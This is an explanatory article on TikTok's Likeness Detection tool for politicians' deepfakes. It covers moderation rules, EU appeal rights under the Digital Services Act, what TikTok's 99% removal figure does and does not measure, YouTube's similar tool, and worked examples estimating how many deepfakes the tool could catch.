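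Neither the 2025 guidelines nor the California filing sets a time limit for deciding a report. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content in a timely and diligent way, but it doesn't set a specific deadline either. People who file ordinary reports can follow them under "Report Records" in the app's Safety Center. TikTok says it doesn't tell uploaders who reported them, though someone who posts a deepfake of a single politician could probably guess that the politician reported it.

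### What TikTok can do about the video and the account

TikTok removes videos that contain anything on the "not allowed" lists in its guidelines. If the only problem is a missing AI label, TikTok can remove the video, restrict it or add the label itself, depending on how much harm the video could cause. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) advises creators to add the label before TikTok does.

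A video that is misleading but less harmful may stay on the platform without appearing in the For You feed. TikTok can also add a warning or take no action.

Each violation adds a strike to the uploader's account, and enough strikes under one policy can lead to a permanent ban. Some violations count more than others, and strikes expire after 90 days. TikTok can ban an account without waiting for several strikes if the account deceptively impersonates someone or exists only to break the rules.

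To support free expression, TikTok applies different penalties to the accounts of politicians, parties, governments and news organisations. It can ban them immediately for a serious violation. For repeated lesser violations, instead of banning them, it may temporarily keep their posts out of the For You feed and their followers' feeds, or in limited circumstances stop them posting. If a party's official account shares a deepfake of a rival politician, the usual rules apply to the video, but the account may get a milder penalty than an anonymous account would.

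### Cuts to moderation staff

In 2025 TikTok described moderation cuts that covered both jobs and locations, according to an AFP story published by CP24. About 150 moderators in Berlin faced losing their jobs that year, and some went on strike. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred jobs in Britain at risk, mostly in moderation and safety.

TikTok says it is using more automation mainly because large language models can moderate more precisely, consistently and quickly than people, and because software spares staff from distressing material. During 2024, the number of videos that human moderators removed for shocking or graphic content fell by 60% as software took on more of them. AFP adds that platforms also want to save money on human checks, a reason TikTok doesn't emphasise.

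The 60% figure is good evidence that software can take over work involving gore, which is visible in the picture. It provides little evidence about political deepfakes, where the reviewer may need to know a minister's real policy or recognise a joke about last week's debate. TikTok itself lists misinformation and harassment among the subjects that need human understanding of context.

TikTok moderates in more than 70 languages. A Greek candidate needs to know how many of its moderators read Greek and will be working on election night. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their moderation staffing for each official EU language, but those figures don't show how many moderators will be working on a particular night.

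### Four reports and how the rules apply

Suppose a minister reports a video with an AI label in which they appear to recommend an investment scheme. TikTok bans this video because it shows a public figure supporting a product they never endorsed and promotes a fake investment offer. The ban on misleading content of this kind applies even when the uploader has labelled it. The moderator only has to establish that the endorsement is false. A public denial from the minister's office of any link to the scheme helps, because a genuine recommendation dubbed into another language with AI might look much the same.

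Suppose a prime minister reports a labelled parody that shows them as a medieval king taxing windmills. The guidelines allow spoofs, even without the prime minister's consent. They list "a public figure being degraded" as an example of content that misleads people, so a humiliating sketch that misleads nobody should stay up. The moderator has to judge whether the joke is obvious and whether the video amounts to sexual content or harassment. TikTok might leave the video up but keep it out of the For You feed.

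The third report is about a realistic, unlabelled video of a candidate conceding defeat while people are still voting. If the speech is fake, the text again calls for removing the video, even if a label is added, because it misleads people about an election and attributes a statement to the candidate that they didn't make.

But candidates sometimes concede early, and a moderator may need to consult a fact-checker or find a statement from the campaign. Until then, the rule on unconfirmed realistic content should keep the video out of recommendations. How quickly TikTok applies that rule could matter more than the final decision, because a removal the next morning would come after the polls had closed.

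In the last case, a candidate reports genuine footage of themselves insulting pensioners and claims that AI made it. The AI rule doesn't justify removing an authentic, unedited clip. But the clip's authenticity is hard to prove, because genuine videos rarely carry Content Credentials and classifiers make mistakes. A moderator could look for a longer recording, another camera angle or a journalist who was in the room.

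Deepfakes make it easier for people to deny real evidence, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". TikTok's temporary limits could increase that advantage. If moderators sent the clip to fact-checkers two days before the vote, it would lose most of its new viewers just when voters needed to see it. TikTok's US terms forbid unfounded reports, but a reviewer would struggle to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

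TikTok also keeps real, unedited footage out of the For You feed if the uploader presents it misleadingly out of context. It treats cutting a quotation to change its meaning as significant editing.

### Could politicians use the tool against satire?

Before Likeness Detection, a politician's office could only complain about parodies it came across. The tool can show the politician AI parodies and provide a way to report each one. This makes complaining easier, and some complaints will be about jokes that the politician simply dislikes. A moderator with a long queue may find it safer to remove a video than to risk leaving up a deepfake of a minister. Satirists who lose a few videos this way may choose safer targets.

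A public figure's objection is not enough to have a video removed. The video must also mislead people or do some other listed harm, so a politician's report only starts a review. This consent rule will disappoint many enrolled politicians, but it is the strongest protection for satirists because it prevents presidents from blocking AI satire about themselves simply by objecting.

TikTok also has public interest exceptions for satire, art, education and documentary work that would otherwise break a rule. YouTube, which has its own tool, similarly says it preserves parody and satire, even when they criticise world leaders. Both companies keep some discretion. TikTok says it "may" allow content under an exception, and even then it can add a warning or keep the video out of the For You feed.

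Deadpan satire is the most at risk of removal. For example, a fake address might show a prime minister calmly explaining, in their usual tone, that hospitals will now charge for chairs. The joke depends on sounding plausible, and the video shows a public figure taking a position they have never taken. TikTok doesn't explain in its guidelines how many viewers a video must fool before it counts as misleading, or how much an AI label helps. It suggests that creators use captions, stickers or a voiceover to make their purpose clear, which lowers the risk but can spoil the joke.

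The written rules protect satirists fairly well, but reviewers can still make mistakes, and TikTok could still limit a video's reach without telling its creator. If TikTok published how many reports come from politicians and how many of those it rejects, people could see whether politicians are misusing the tool.

### How an uploader can challenge a decision

TikTok notifies people when it removes their video, gives a reason and lets them appeal to its moderators. If it only keeps a video out of the For You feed, US users must turn on analytics before they can find the reason and appeal through the app's analytics menu, so a satirist who hasn't done so may think the video was just unpopular.

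Uploaders in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires TikTok to send them a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content, including by reducing its visibility. The statement must state the rule or law TikTok relied on, the facts behind the decision, whether automation was used and how to challenge the decision. It may name the person who sent a notice only where strictly necessary.

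Under Article 20, the uploader then has at least six months to complain to TikTok free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on that complaint, so software can't make it alone. If the complaint shows that the video didn't break any rules, TikTok must reverse its original decision without undue delay.

People whose notices TikTok has rejected can also use the same system, so a politician can use it if their report counted as a formal notice.

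If the two sides still disagree, Article 21 lets the user take the case to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, accepts disputes about TikTok. Users must be charged only a small fee or nothing. TikTok has to take part in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind the company, and the user can still go to court.

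These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If TikTok wrongly removes a parody three weeks before an election, the satirist may not win the case until long after the vote.

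## How well does likeness detection work?

TikTok has published no accuracy figures for Likeness Detection, so outsiders can't yet tell how well it works. TikTok says it removes over 99% of rule-breaking AI content before anyone reports it, but that figure doesn't measure how many deepfakes TikTok misses. YouTube has run a similar tool for longer but has described the results only in general terms.

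### Results from TikTok's tool

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published statistics on how many people have enrolled, how many matches they have received, how many videos TikTok has removed as a result, or how long its decisions took. No user or outside tester seems to have published a detailed account of the tool. In *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, a short article on an AI news site, Chen (2026) points out that TikTok launched the tool without accuracy figures.

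This is not surprising two weeks into a gradual rollout, but TikTok had been testing the tool in the United States since at least July, and the press reports of the London event include no results from that test.

### What the 99% figure measures

The 99% figure, which IT之家 took from TikTok's press release, can cover only violations that TikTok has found, so it doesn't show what share of rule-breaking AI videos escape TikTok's checks.

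TikTok's regular enforcement reports use the same kind of percentage. *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reported that TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them before any user reported them and 98.4% within 24 hours of posting. That leaves about 18,000 removed videos that stayed up for more than a day. The figures cover every kind of violation and exclude rule-breaking videos that were still online.

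Suppose TikTok removes 10,000 rule-breaking AI videos in a month, 9,900 of them before a report and 100 afterwards. With P for removals before a report, R for removals after one and M for violations that TikTok misses, the two percentages are:

published share = P / (P + R)

share of all violations = P / (P + R + M)

M doesn't appear in the first formula, so the published share stays at 99% however many videos TikTok misses.

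| Violations missed | Published share | Share of all violations removed before a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 99% | 10% |

A convincing deepfake can help keep the published share high. Viewers who believe the video don't report it, so it is left out of the calculation.

If Likeness Detection works well, it could lower the published share of removed deepfakes that TikTok found itself. If enrolled people's reports led TikTok to remove another 300 deepfakes that month, that share would fall from 99% (9,900 out of 10,000) to 96% (9,900 out of 10,300), although fewer deepfakes would remain on the platform. TikTok might avoid this drop by counting those removals as its own finds, since its software produced the matches.

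The 99% figure also combines very different kinds of AI content. TikTok could remove nearly all AI-made nudity and gore, which software recognises fairly easily, and still miss many fake political speeches.

### TikTok's removal figures for Europe

*TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) states that removals of rule-breaking AI content in 30 EU and neighbouring countries fell by 53% in the first half of 2025, to fewer than 25,000. Greer, who works on public policy for TikTok in Brussels, presented this under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns". Creators labelled more than 8.7 million AI videos in the same period, and TikTok automatically labelled about 5.5 million.

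Better labelling may explain part of the fall, because some videos break the rules only by lacking a label. But removals would also fall if TikTok's software missed more violations, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

Views of the removed AI videos fell by 47%, slightly less than the number of videos did, so the average removed video had about 13% more views than the average in the previous six months. A few viral videos could account for this small increase, but it doesn't suggest that TikTok was catching AI violations earlier.

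### YouTube's first year

YouTube began developing its tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and tested it with prominent creators such as MrBeast. *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (Axios, September 2025) reported that the tool was opening to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. But according to Social Media Today, only a small number of creators received it in October.

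YouTube added its pilot group of officials, journalists and candidates in March 2026. *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) announced in April that YouTube was opening the tool to celebrities and other entertainers. They didn't need a YouTube channel to use it, and talent agencies had helped adapt it for them. On 18 May, Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that everyone over 18 would get access in the following weeks.

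The closest thing to a result is YouTube's statement in March that creators had asked it to remove relatively few videos over the previous year, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Amjad Hanif, who runs creator products at YouTube, said most of what the tool found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". Axios gave no figures for enrolled people, matches or removal requests to support this, and YouTube declined to name the people in the political pilot.

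Hanif may well be right. A fan's AI clip of a popular streamer can bring the streamer new viewers, and few creators would want to remove free publicity. But there are other reasons people would make few removal requests. The tool can show people genuine footage of themselves, which they can't have removed under YouTube's privacy rules. If 1,000 matches led to 10 removal requests, the other 990 might be harmless deepfakes, real clips or videos that nobody had time to review.

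The number of requests also can't show how many deepfakes the tool missed. YouTube acknowledges on its help page that the tool misses some, says it is still tuning the software and asks people to report them by hand. It tells people with few or no matches that this is normal and that it hasn't detected unauthorised use. Because the tool misses some deepfakes, an empty list is weak evidence that there are none of that person.

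Likeness claims on YouTube can now block a video. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that uploaders can dispute these claims on four kinds of grounds. A blocked video doesn't add a strike to the uploader's account. The share of disputes that uploaders win would help measure how often claims are wrong, though it would miss wrong claims that uploaders don't dispute.

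### What YouTube's experience suggests about TikTok

YouTube's rollout took about eight months from the September 2025 announcement to general access. At the same pace, TikTok's tool would reach everyone eligible in July 2027, after France's presidential election. The comparison is rough because TikTok planned to include politicians from the start and hasn't said it will open the tool to all adults.

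TikTok's enrolled people will probably also find that many matches aren't worth reporting. Parodies, fan videos and harmless edits are common on both platforms.

Hanif's explanation doesn't apply well to politicians. Hanif was describing creators, whose income depends on attention, whereas a minister gains nothing from a fake announcement of a tax rise. Politicians may therefore want to report a larger share of their matches. Their reports may also succeed less often, since TikTok doesn't remove an AI video of a public figure just because that person didn't consent.

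YouTube lets people filter matches by number of views and channel size, so a campaign aide could review a fake with 300,000 views before one with 12. The reports of TikTok's launch don't mention a similar filter.

### A study of accounts posing as politicians

Finding a suspicious account does not guarantee that TikTok will remove it. In *The big loophole (and how to close it)*, the Berlin-based organisation Democracy Reporting International identified 116 TikTok accounts that looked as if they belonged to politicians or parties but whose connection to them was unclear. It found the accounts between May and July 2024, around the European Parliament and French elections. They promoted 31 candidates or parties in 15 EU countries and had nearly 3 million followers in total.

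The researchers found the accounts through manual spot checks and reported them to TikTok, which removed 51 of the 116 (44%). Many of the other 65 were still online when the organisation published its findings, although they carried no sign of being fan accounts. TikTok removed one account imitating the French politician Jordan Bardella only after a second report. The researchers published no removal times, so the study can't show how quickly TikTok acted.

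The study predates Likeness Detection, and most of these accounts reposted real party videos, not deepfakes. The sample wasn't random, so 44% is not an estimate of how often TikTok acts on reports in general. Some of the 65 accounts may have qualified as fan accounts, which TikTok allows. TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said it was already reviewing some of the accounts.

Even so, TikTok had the names of all 116 accounts in the study, and the outcome depended on how it interpreted and enforced its rules. Better detection can't fix problems with those decisions, because Likeness Detection gives TikTok's reviewers more cases to judge without changing how they apply the rules.

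The accounts also seemed to benefit the politicians they imitated. A candidate has little reason to report an account that makes them look more popular. The same would apply to a flattering deepfake, such as an AI video of the candidate rescuing people from a flood. Voters could be misled if the candidate, the only person who received the match, chose not to report it.

TikTok has acted against more clear-cut impersonation. Greer wrote that TikTok had banned nearly 3,000 accounts impersonating governments, politicians or parties as part of its election work in the first half of 2025. The total shows that such accounts are common, but calculating the share TikTok caught would also require the number that stayed online.

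### How many deepfakes could the tool remove?

Likeness Detection works only if the person shown has already enrolled, the software finds the video, the person reports it, and TikTok then agrees that it breaks the rules. If a few deepfakes get through at each step, many can get through overall.

This example uses invented rates. It starts with 100 rule-breaking deepfakes of politicians and assumes that TikTok looks for faces only in videos it has identified as AI-generated.

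| Step | Share that gets through | Deepfakes left |
|---|---|---|
| The politician has enrolled | 40% | 40 |
| TikTok identifies the video as AI-generated | 60% | 24 |
| The face search finds the politician | 90% | 22 |
| The politician reviews and reports the match | 80% | 17 |
| TikTok removes the video | 85% | 15 |

The tool removes about 15 of the 100 deepfakes in this case, although no single step after enrolment loses more than 40% of the deepfakes that reach it. A perfect face search would raise the total only to 16, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 29. If the real rates are similar, TikTok could remove more deepfakes by persuading politicians to enrol than by improving its face matching.

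The example may understate the share of deepfakes that enrolment covers. Forgers probably make more deepfakes of presidents and party leaders than of backbenchers, and well-known politicians have staff who can remind them to enrol. If 40% of politicians enrolled, they might be the subjects of 70% of the deepfakes. TikTok's ordinary checks could also remove some of the 85 deepfakes that the tool doesn't.

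The tool leaves out certain groups of people, including politicians who don't qualify, those who don't want to give TikTok their face data, and those in small parties who have never heard of it. A deepfake of a council candidate may reach fewer people, but it could matter more in a contest decided by 200 votes, and few journalists may be covering the race.

### Views before removal

An enrolled person can act only after somebody has posted the video, and many of its views may come before TikTok makes a decision. Suppose half of a deepfake's eventual views come in the first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on. If TikTok removes it after *t* hours, the share of views this prevents is:

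share prevented = 0.5^(t / 12)

Removal after six hours would prevent 71% of the views, compared with 25% after a day and 6% after two days. These numbers depend on the invented 12-hour figure. Removal would prevent a larger share of the views of a fake investment advert that circulates for weeks, so the tool may be more effective against scams than against a rumour on the eve of an election.

The delay includes the time before the person checks for matches. A politician who checks once a day would see a new match after 12 hours on average, and TikTok would receive a report only after that. The notifications that Kitson described could shorten the wait considerably if somebody is on duty to read them.

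TikTok can act sooner when its own software finds a violation. According to Greer, 90% of the violating election content TikTok removed in Europe in the first half of 2025 came down before anyone viewed it, up from 75%. Like the 99% figure, this percentage covers only removed content.

### Copies and deliberate evasion

TikTok's tool searches only TikTok. By the time TikTok removes a fake, viewers may have downloaded it and posted it on X or sent it over WhatsApp, and the politician would have to find those copies some other way. A politician who wants the same kind of search on YouTube has to enrol there too, with another identity check and selfie.

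TikTok (2025) acknowledged that copies can also return to the platform without the AI labels the originals carried. The tool could then find the original and miss the copy, even though both show the same face.

Some political groups already try to avoid TikTok's automated checks. Democracy Reporting International cites Kieran Murphy's study of a Telegram channel that the youth wing of the German far-right party AfD used to coordinate its TikTok campaigns in 2024. The channel's organisers encouraged members to open many accounts and to alter videos so that automatic moderation wouldn't catch them. They were trying to spread the party's own material, not deepfakes of opponents, but people who make deepfakes could organise in the same way.

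Likeness Detection does have one advantage against such people, because it shows matches only to the enrolled person. A forger can't easily tell whether the search missed a video or the politician saw it and decided not to report it.

### What the tool adds

Before Likeness Detection, a politician's office had to find fakes by searching for the politician's name, watching hostile accounts or waiting for someone to send a link. A name search misses videos whose captions leave the name out. Manual checking is also slow; the researchers who found those 116 accounts needed several rounds of it over about three months. Even a tool that finds half of the deepfakes would be a large improvement for a politician who had been finding one in ten.

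People could ask YouTube to remove AI fakes of their face or voice before it introduced its own detection tool. Hanif told Axios in 2025 that the new technology would "scale that protection". This is probably the best argument for TikTok's tool too, because people can't report a video they don't know exists.

Identity checks also help TikTok establish who is making a report. An ordinary report that a video misuses a minister's face could come from the minister, a supporter or a stranger making trouble, but a report from an enrolled person comes from an account whose owner has proved who they are. This matters most for creators who count as private people, since their lack of consent can be enough for removal. For a politician, it makes a denial easier to attribute, though the politician could still be lying.

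A match can be useful even if TikTok rejects the report. For example, a candidate who learns that a fake resignation speech is circulating can publish a denial, warn local journalists and brief volunteers before they go canvassing.

### How outsiders could test it

Independent researchers could measure the tool's miss rate without access to TikTok's systems. They would need enrolled volunteers who agree to harmless deepfakes of themselves. The researchers would post these videos from unconnected accounts, some with the marks that AI generators add and some without, and count how many appeared among the volunteers' matches. Indicator used a similar approach to test whether platforms label AI videos.

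Such a test would need a fair number of videos to be informative. If the tool found 45 out of 50, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The researchers would also have to repeat the test as generators improved.

TikTok could more easily say, from its own records, how many matches enrolled people report, how many of those videos it removes and how long each decision takes. For a candidate, the typical time between a report and a removal would be more useful than the 99% figure.
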